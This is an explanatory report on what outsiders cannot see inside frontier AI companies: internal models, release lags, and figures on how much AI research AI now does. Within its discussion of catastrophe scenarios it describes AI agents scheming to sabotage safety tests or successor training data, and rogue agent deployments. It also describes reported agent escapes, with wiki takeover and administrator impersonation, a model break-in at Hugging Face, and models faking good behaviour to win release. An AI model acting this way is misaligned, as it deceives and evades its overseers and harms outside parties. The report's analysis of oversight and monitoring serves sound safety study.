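# What outsiders cannot see inside AI companies, and how it affects judgements about AI catastrophe scenarios

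## Which signs would tell the scenarios apart, and who can see them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Examples include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and several Chinese companies. They sell access to their models and also use them internally, mainly to write software and do research on the next generation of models. AI agents now do much of this work. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, running code and using other tools, without a person directing each step.

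Several accounts of how AI could end in catastrophe start from this internal use. People who hold different accounts can agree about what the public models do but disagree about things the public mostly does not see, such as how capable the unreleased models are, how much of the research is done by AI, and what the agents are allowed to do without asking anyone.

### Origins of the concern

At the start of 2025, many safety policies at frontier developers centred on testing models before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), a short post from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, argued that this was not enough. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because the main danger is to the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it, and can do so before release.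 Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model itself, working as an agent, may sabotage research or copy itself to outside hardware. Testing just before release comes too late to prevent these harms. METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use and to be open about the risks of unreleased models. Two months later, METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) recommended that the US government measure how far the leading developers had automated their research and come to rely on AI.

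That April, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published a much longer treatment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Read strictly, this definition excludes any model the company also sells. A wider definition, covering any use of a model by the company that built it, is more useful because the company can give even a released model access to code and training runs that no customer can reach.

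Stix and colleagues worried that humans might lose control of the AI systems that do the research, or that a few people at the company might use a hidden lead to gather power, in the extreme case against an elected government. They acknowledged that much of this was conjecture, because companies had published very little about how they used their own models. Companies have since published somewhat more. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a later Apollo report, cites Anthropic's own figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026.

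### Four scenarios and the sign each predicts

In one scenario, AI automates AI research and capability suddenly surges, because each better model speeds up work on the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate shrink to months. Stix and colleagues give a smaller worked example. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold each year, so that after a year the same performance takes a third of the computing power. If AI researchers raise the yearly factor from 3 to 9, the same threefold improvement takes only half a year, since 9^(1/2) = 3. The model developed in that half-year can then take over the research, and progress may speed up again.

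The strongest single sign of a surge would be a progress speed-up that rises from one model generation to the next. The progress speed-up is the factor by which model capabilities improve faster than in an earlier period. (It differs from researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's output, which could be large while models improve no faster than before.) If the progress speed-up levelled off while AI did more and more of the work, that would be strong evidence against a surge, because something else would have to be limiting the pace. A single measurement is much weaker evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put that company's speed-up at roughly two, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

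Humans could lose control of AI gradually, without any sudden change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and includes a slow form in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Inside a company, the slow form would look fairly mundane. Reviewers would come to trust machine-written code too readily, nobody would close the gaps in monitoring, and policies would drift. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) places the end point where staff can no longer reliably audit, reverse or halt what AI does to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

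The underlying process is delegation, in which AI agents decide and act without a person approving each step. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding which research to pursue and whether to go ahead. They judge that the last has been delegated least so far. Whether people still catch bad work is a better sign of this scenario than how many approvals they give, because a person who approves everything adds no control. To measure this, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in the agents' output, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. A catch rate that held steady as the volume of work grew would be stronger evidence against gradual loss of control than any written policy, and a falling rate would be evidence for it. Outside testers, including Apollo,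 have run such tests on the automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published equivalent for the human reviewers.

A third possibility is that a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, covertly takes harmful actions. Stix and colleagues call the covert, strategic pursuit of such goals "scheming". Such an agent would do its assigned work well enough to keep its access while weakening a safety test or tampering with its successor's training data. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines a modest version of this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR calls it a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

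One confirmed case of an agent hiding sabotage from its developer would make this scenario much more probable, whereas a clean record makes it less probable only to the extent that someone would have noticed sabotage. Standard alignment tests are a poor guarantee of that. Pistillo and colleagues report that such tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Narrow access and permissions would be more reassuring, at least about the size of the harm. Without access to its successor's training data, for example, an agent could not tamper with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists an agent's access (the channels and resources it can reach) and its permissions (the actions it may take) among the factors that affect how severe a loss of control could be.

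In the remaining scenario, steady progress, capabilities rise at a fairly even pace, each model's faults come to light while they are still small, and developers and governments have time to correct them. Past progress gives this scenario some support. Stix and colleagues themselves wrote that the rate of progress had been publicly visible and relatively predictable for a decade. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, though by its account capability research gets far more money than safety research and moves faster. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July 2026 models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the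 company's early-warning threshold.

The strongest evidence for the steady-progress scenario would be that companies reliably fix serious faults, once found, in less time than passes between model generations, because mistakes would then not pile up. The scenario's other predictions are mostly that certain things will not happen, such as a growing speed-up or hidden sabotage. An outsider who sees neither cannot tell whether they are absent or out of sight.

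The scenarios can also overlap. A misaligned agent could do more damage at a company where few people check the work and each model quickly helps to build the next. The agent could pass its bad goals on to later models, which Pistillo and colleagues call a "misalignment cycle". So evidence for one of the three dangerous scenarios is not necessarily evidence against the other two, though it is evidence against steady progress.

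### Who can see the signs

Access differs sharply from sign to sign. "Invited evaluators" below are outside organisations, such as METR, that a company lets in by agreement.

| Sign | Where it arises | Staff | Invited evaluators | Governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best internal model | Training and testing before release | Yes | At times; METR had access at four companies in early 2026 | Where a company shares it | Mostly after release |
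| Share of research done by AI | Code, experiment records, staff surveys | Yes | In part | Mainly what companies publish | What companies publish, each by its own measure |
| Progress speed-up | Test scores of successive internal models | Yes, with much uncertainty | In part, at Anthropic | Mainly published estimates | Published estimates, without most of the evidence |
| Agents' permissions | Internal access settings and approval rules | Yes | In part | No regular view | Scattered company statements |
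| Internal incidents | Agent logs and monitoring | Those that someone catches | When a company invites them | Mostly after disclosure | After disclosure, or when the agents reach outsiders |
| Public benchmark scores | Tests of released models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Products | The market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only staff regularly see the first five signs, and even they do not see everything. A company cannot record an incident that its monitors miss, and METR found that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence on acceleration. Evaluators see a lot when a company invites them. Lorica reports that for the Anthropic assessment, a small METR team spent 11 weeks with internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased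 models.

Governments are often not much better placed than newspaper readers to see these signs. Pistillo and colleagues write that companies disclose what they have delegated "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics". The reports that companies publish with new models describe the models, not how the companies organise their research. When a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agent incidents in September 2026, it sought testimony from METR's president, Chris Painter. He told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed from AI systems (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

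The public may not learn of incidents until months after they happen. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, dates the first escapes of agents within OpenAI to May 2026 and the company's first public account to the end of July. The post is written from the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), which rejects the word "rogue" as misleading, describes a similar delay. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and in late May some of them edited it under a name imitating an administrator's. The public heard of it in early September, although OpenAI had apparently known long before. Those agents left traces on a website that other people ran, but an agent that altered a test suite on the company's own servers would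 not, so the public record probably leans towards incidents that reached systems outside the companies.

Anyone can see benchmark scores and products, but they mostly concern released models, and for a time they could look much the same in a hidden surge as in steady progress. Public data can also suggest acceleration when no company is growing faster than before. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 so far. But OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes.

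### Why the most telling signs fall inside

The first user of a new model is the company that built it. Researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, so the developer has a strong reason to immediately use a model that can do part of their job. Stix and colleagues expected competition to strengthen this tendency, since releasing a model also gives rivals access to it, and they thought some of the best models might never be released. But developers also have a strong incentive to release models, because, as Todd points out, revenue from customers pays for more computing power. It seems safer to predict a release lag, the time between a model's first wide use inside the company and its availability to outsiders, than permanent secrecy. Even a lag is enough to hide the early signs of a surge from the public.

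Researchers disagree more about whether outsiders could spot a surge from its physical footprint. Stix and colleagues argue that a surge driven by better software would need little extra hardware, so people who track chips and data centres might notice nothing. Pistillo and colleagues, however, treat computing power as a bottleneck for AI progress, and cite leading researchers who think that even the most brilliant staff would achieve less than today's staff if they had a hundredth of the computing power. If experiments do need that much computing power, a large surge should eventually show up in construction and electricity use. The evidence from Anthropic somewhat favours Stix and colleagues' view, at least for a modest speed-up, because METR is confident, according to Lorica, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration it found. It is weaker evidence on whether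 a much larger surge could stay invisible.

Commercial secrecy hides some of the remaining evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is understandable, but it makes the surge scenario harder to judge from outside, because details of how AI speeds up research would also help competitors speed up theirs. Publishing only the conclusions does not solve this. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that scientists outside the companies need the underlying evidence to form their own views.

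## How long models are used inside companies before release

Some of what the public cannot see inside AI companies becomes visible later, when models are released. The longer the delay and the faster models are improving at the time, the more the public is missing.

### From training to release

Developers save versions of a model during training, and staff can start using an early one before the final version exists. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on the model, says that early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. This worried Anthropic enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, which it had never done before. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not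 damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, and staff got an early version on 24 February 2026.

Outside testing can overlap with internal use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, which tested it for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Such testers know of a model before the public does, but they may not publish anything until the company has announced it. METR's policy, for example, is to publish a model's time horizon only once the model is public. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks.

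Some models then go to a few partners or customers. Anthropic staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days when the company announced it on 7 April and offered it, for cybersecurity work only, to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, treats those six weeks as typical, since developers generally use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the successor to Gemini 4 Argon, was available only to selected users when Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, put it at the top of its index in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

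General release comes last, and the public may get a different model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, but it has extra filters that block some uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes Mythos 5 as the company's most capable model yet, though only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. So the public waited 105 days from 24 February for a model of roughly that class. The wait continued for cybersecurity, because Fable 5 passes such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A general release can also be undone. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*.

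### Dated cases

OpenAI has several times revealed an unreleased model by publishing its results in mathematics. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, said the company would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability "for several months" (quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "many months" (quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit). OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, but not the gold-medal model. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes this as part of a pattern in which companies increasingly keep systems hidden that are well ahead of the public ones.

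The pattern continued in 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, credits its results to an internal version of Astra, the company's "next major model". On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by another internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model had produced OpenAI's September proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly.

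An accident revealed another unreleased model. In July 2026, during a security test that was supposed to stay inside OpenAI, a combination of the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's later clarification that one of them was an "internal-only research prototype" that the company had never meant to release.

| Model | In internal use | How the public learned of it | Release lag |
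|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gold-medal mathematics model | By July 2025 | Contest result, July 2025 | "Many months", as forecast by Altman |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 42 days to partners; no general release after four months |
| OpenAI's research prototype | By July 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Endless, since OpenAI never planned a release |
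| Astra | By 1 August 2026 | Ten mathematical results | Unknown; OpenAI has since released Astra models |
| OpenAI's model behind the 722 manuscripts | By September 2026 | Navier-Stokes proof | Still unreleased on 7 October 2026 |

Only Mythos Preview has a published date for the start of wide internal use. Internal use of the OpenAI models began no later than the date the public learned of them, so any lag counted from that date is a minimum. The cases are also a biased sample, because a model makes news if it wins a mathematics contest or breaks into another company's systems, but not if it is released after two uneventful weeks of internal use.

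Information about a model's risks can arrive later than the model itself. Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report arguing how dangerous its models are. The August 2026 report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR published its outside review of the section on automated research on 5 November, so anyone who waited for an independent opinion was reading about the models Anthropic had 113 days earlier.

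### How far ahead the internal model is

A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how much models improve in that time. Suppose that time horizons double every d months, and that the public always gets a model L months after staff do. The best public model today is the best one staff had L months ago, so the best internal model's time horizon is 2^(L/d) times as long.

| Doubling time | Lag of 6 weeks | Lag of 2 months | Lag of 15 weeks | Lag of 6 months |
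|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.81 |
| 3.5 months | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.98 | 3.28 |
| 1.75 months | 1.73 | 2.21 | 3.92 | 10.8 |

For instance, if the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.5 months and the lag before release is two months, staff would have a model that handles 15-hour tasks while the best public model handles 10-hour ones. Halving the doubling time would square the ratio between the two task lengths, so the same lag hides the most when progress is fastest, which is also when outsiders have the most reason to want to know. To keep the ratio constant, companies would have to shorten the lag in proportion to the doubling time.

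The formula gives an average gap, because capability rises in steps as new models arrive. Suppose a company finishes a model every two and a half months and keeps each one inside for six weeks. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the public would have the same model as staff a bit under half the time and be behind by a factor of 1.64 the rest of the time. Mythos Preview was a larger step than the earlier trend predicted, so the formula probably understates the gap for that model.

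Which row of the table applies now depends on how fast time horizons are doubling. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The post's best guess was that this pace would not last, because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing power.

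It has become difficult to check whether that slowdown happened. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable results for time horizons above 16 hours, and the best models reached that range in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours, with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later and had one of about 12 hours. Taken literally, these figures imply a doubling time of two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the five-hour figure is exact, the results are compatible with almost no improvement or with a doubling every three weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models were improving fast in the capabilities most relevant to AI research,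 and that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

The bottom row of the table is more speculative. It halves a doubling time of 3.5 months to 1.75 months, because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up roughly twofold. But METR measured that speed-up on a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and nobody has shown that time horizons sped up by the same amount.

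*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) supports a more basic objection to using METR's time horizons at all. It compares extrapolations from them with data that OpenAI and Google published on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant error of this kind would not affect the formula, because it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If this is right, d is larger for real work than for benchmark tasks, and a given lag hides less capability that would be useful in research.

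METR's assessment of Anthropic includes a chart of model scores, with some unreleased models under anonymous labels. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of these share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. dprkay guesses that each pair consists of two versions of one model. If so, the version that staff have is sometimes barely better than the public one, but this rough comparison doesn't cover models that had no public counterpart yet.

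### Whether the lag is growing

Safety testing is one reason to expect longer lags. Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic did not make generally available despite publishing a system card for it, and the company cited the model's cyber capabilities as the main reason. Ordinary product work also takes time. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports that OpenAI's Jerry Tworek, describing plans for a "much better version" of the gold-medal model, said public releases now have to be highly polished.

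Cost could have a similar effect, since a company can run an expensive model for a few hundred researchers long before it can afford to offer it to millions of customers. But OpenAI's figures give little support to the idea that cost kept its mathematics models internal. The text used to find Astra's ten results would cost about $2,000 at the prices of Sol, an existing OpenAI model, although Astra itself may cost more to run. Each result in the October release took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute.

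Secrecy is harder to assess. A released model helps rivals, who can use it for their own research or train their models on its output. Anthropic withholds some of this help in Fable 5 with filters that detect attempts to train other models on its output, as well as work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Such filters give a company less reason to delay a release. But they also create a gap between what staff and the public can do with a model, and this gap remains after release, because Anthropic's staff can presumably still use the full model to build its successor. The gap may matter more than the release lag to outsiders judging the surge scenario, since research on new models is the work that drives a surge.

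Competition pushes companies to release models earlier, because a company that waits loses customers to rivals. The intervals between releases have become short. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by two and a half months, Fable 5 came two months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic published a system card for Fable 5.1 later in 2026. However, a company could release a model every month and still have used each one internally for three months first, so frequent releases do not prove that the lag between internal use and release is short.

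The public cases are too few and too selective to show whether the lag between internal use and release has changed. But the capability gap between internal and public models has probably grown. If the doubling time did fall from seven months to 3.5, companies would have had to halve their lags to keep that gap the same, and there is no sign that they did.

### The dispute over delaying release

The argument for delaying release is the risk of misuse. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could, on its own, discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Had the company released it to everyone at once, attackers would have had it as soon as the people who repair those systems. Limited access gave defenders a head start and gave Anthropic time to build safeguards for a general release. Anthropic says that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards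 is extremely difficult, though not impossible, which suggests that the delay had a concrete benefit.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published an opposing argument in June 2026. The post, *Beware delaying public deployment*, recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. Its main concern is a takeover by a misaligned AI, or by a few people who control one. The post argues that a safety check just before release would come too late, even if the takeover happened only after a very capable model became public. An earlier model, working inside the company, would already have built that model and shaped its goals. By the time of the check, the dangerous model may be able to fake good behaviour, escape or win the political fight over its own release.

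Delaying release also has drawbacks, according to the post. A larger gap between internal and public models gives society less time to understand each new capability before the next one arrives, and gives more power to whoever has the internal model. Safety researchers outside the company have to study weaker systems. Giving access only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of public release, according to the same post. Mathematicians have made a similar complaint. Constantin reports that an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, which OpenAI had consulted, warned that research on private models could create a "two-tier system" and asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on such models.

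The post concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term, and that future models may pose real risks of helping someone make a biological weapon, where defence is harder than in cybersecurity. The author thinks the biggest drawback of early release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research at rival companies, but tentatively judges that the benefits outweigh this. The author would also welcome delays to internal use, and delaying release might be a first step towards them.

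The post argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, since the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. That conclusion seems hasty, because a wave of cyberattacks could do great damage without being a global catastrophe, and the delay was short enough that the public had a comparable model by June.

The argument is stronger about the problems that delaying public release did not address. Anthropic's staff used the model throughout the delay, after a one-day review. In the system card, Anthropic described problematic actions by early internal versions and problems in its own safety processes that it found only after internal use had begun. For models nearly able to automate AI research, the post therefore suggests that a company release the model to the public before using it for its own research. This would eliminate the release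 lag for the most sensitive kind of work, but the company would give up its head start on rivals and would have to be confident that the model was safe to release at all.

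## How much AI research is done by AI, and what the published figures mean

A hidden model matters more to the catastrophe scenarios if it helps its developer build the next one quickly. Companies now publish some figures on this, but public debate often confuses four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the amount of code each engineer produces, researcher uplift (how much more productive AI makes researchers) and the progress speed-up (how much faster models improve). Only the progress speed-up directly indicates a surge in AI progress, because the other three can grow a lot while models improve only a little faster.

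### The latest figures

Most of the published figures describe Anthropic. Much of the detail comes from its June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*. Two newer numbers come from a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

| Quantity | Latest figure for Anthropic | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 90% in September 2026 (over 80% in May) | Anthropic; the May figure counts lines merged into production code |
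| Code per engineer per day | Over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter of 2026 (8 times in the second) | Anthropic; the second-quarter figure counts merged lines |
| Researcher uplift | About 4 in March 2026 | Anthropic; median guess of 130 research staff in a poll |
| Progress speed-up | About 2 in October 2026 | METR, in part from scores on a capability index |

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat less than fourfold. Its figure for the share of code written by Claude is probably too low, because the company cannot trace every line that Claude wrote, and the untraced lines include some that ordinary software generated. Anthropic's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more when they counted scripts and experimental code, so part of the rise from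 80% to 90% may reflect a different way of counting.

State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a cruder error in a widely shared post, which reported the share of code as a share of engineers.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This is closer to what the surge scenario describes, because it covers research as well as code. But Anthropic's own models did the rating, and they could misjudge their own contribution in ways that a person would notice.

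Even if accurate, the 26% figure would not measure how much faster the research goes. If people still did as much work as before, and the AI-led work added to it was equally valuable, total output would rise by a factor of 1/0.74 = 1.35, but both conditions are guesses. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation uses about six months of data, which is weak evidence for such a large change.

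OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were also writing code faster and running more experiments. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But the available computing power had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of cases. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics because research has many other bottlenecks.

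Google's data, which Naam compared with METR's time horizons, measure the length of real tasks that its agents can complete. This length indicates the agents' ability, but it doesn't translate into a share of research or a speed-up comparable with Anthropic's.

### Why one figure does not give the next

Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code. The company now produces ten times as much code if its engineers still write as much as they used to, but the same amount if AI has only taken over most of their typing. So you can't tell from the share alone how much more code the company produces, let alone how valuable that code is.

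It is harder to infer uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research, from the volume of code AI writes. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. Work that took a day now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 days, so the researcher works 1/0.5625 = 1.78 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. This is Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers. Anthropic reports running into this limit when its engineers produced more code and human code review became a bottleneck.

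But in this example the researcher also produces only 1.78 times as much code per day, since each project contains the same amount of code as before. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much per day, so they must be writing far more code relative to everything else they do. The effect on uplift depends on how useful the extra code is.

Suppose the researcher still spends half the day coding, but now writes eight times as much code in that time and does the same amount of other work as before. Repeating an old day's work with AI would take 0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5 = 0.5625 days, which is about 1.78 times as fast. Doing a day's current work without AI would take 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 = 4.5 days. If asked how much faster AI makes them, the researcher could honestly answer either 1.78 or 4.5. The true gain in value is somewhere between the two, because without AI they would not have bothered to write much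 of today's code.

According to Anthropic's essay, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but presumably nobody would have spent four years on them, so it would be wrong to credit AI with four years of valuable labour.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* avoids this problem by defining uplift in terms of speed. Uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent between its current situation and one in which every employee works X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but gets no help from AI. (Having X times as many employees would be worth much less, because work done in parallel is a poor substitute for faster work.) The paper gives a low-confidence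 guess of about 1.55 for Anthropic with Mythos Preview, far below the staff's figure of 4.

### Kwa's calculation from eight times the code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in code. He assumes that research output depends on two inputs, code and everything else. In his simplest model, a standard one in economics called Cobb-Douglas, output is

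code^b × other work^(1−b),

where b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets b to one half, which was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes that AI gives no help with the other work. The uplift is then 8^0.5 = 2.83. This depends a good deal on b: with b at one third, the uplift would be exactly 2.

Extra code may be a poor substitute for other work. A researcher who needs one good idea per program gains little from being able to write eight programs per idea. Kwa therefore tried a more general model with an adjustable elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, which is low when the two are only useful together and high when one can replace the other. For each elasticity, he calculated how much faster coding must have become to explain eight times as much code per day.

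| Elasticity | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code can substitute for other research work. When code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to other work, so producing eight times the code requires an extremely large speed-up in coding, and the hours this frees up are valuable. When code is a good substitute, researchers code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same volume. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, as the Amdahl's law calculation assumes, code per day could at most double, so an eightfold rise rules that case out, provided that researchers spend their time sensibly.

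Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which lowered the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. But if AI made the rest of the work even 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

This method works unusually well for a factor of eight, because the effects of changing the elasticity nearly cancel when code output has grown about 7.4-fold. They don't cancel for the newer figure. Putting 45 into the same equations gives an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at 1 and 12 at 2. The larger figure is therefore less informative about uplift. A jump from 8 to over 45 in a single quarter also makes it more likely that Anthropic changed what it counts, or that much of the new code is worth little.

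### Objections to the calculation

All of this assumes that a line of code today is worth about as much as a line in 2024. Kwa discusses several ways this could be wrong.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. The range is wide because only ten developers had completed tasks both with and without AI. Adjusting for a middling value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold, and reduces the uplift in the model with low-stakes and high-stakes code to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than a factor of about two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Code per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level in early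 2026, and later to 8 times.

Researchers may also produce code that they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Researchers may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Some of the growth may come from people who don't do research, since Anthropic counts everyone who contributes code, including those who work on its products.

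Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. In Kwa's simplest model, that would mean an uplift of about 1.6, almost exactly Redwood Research's guess.

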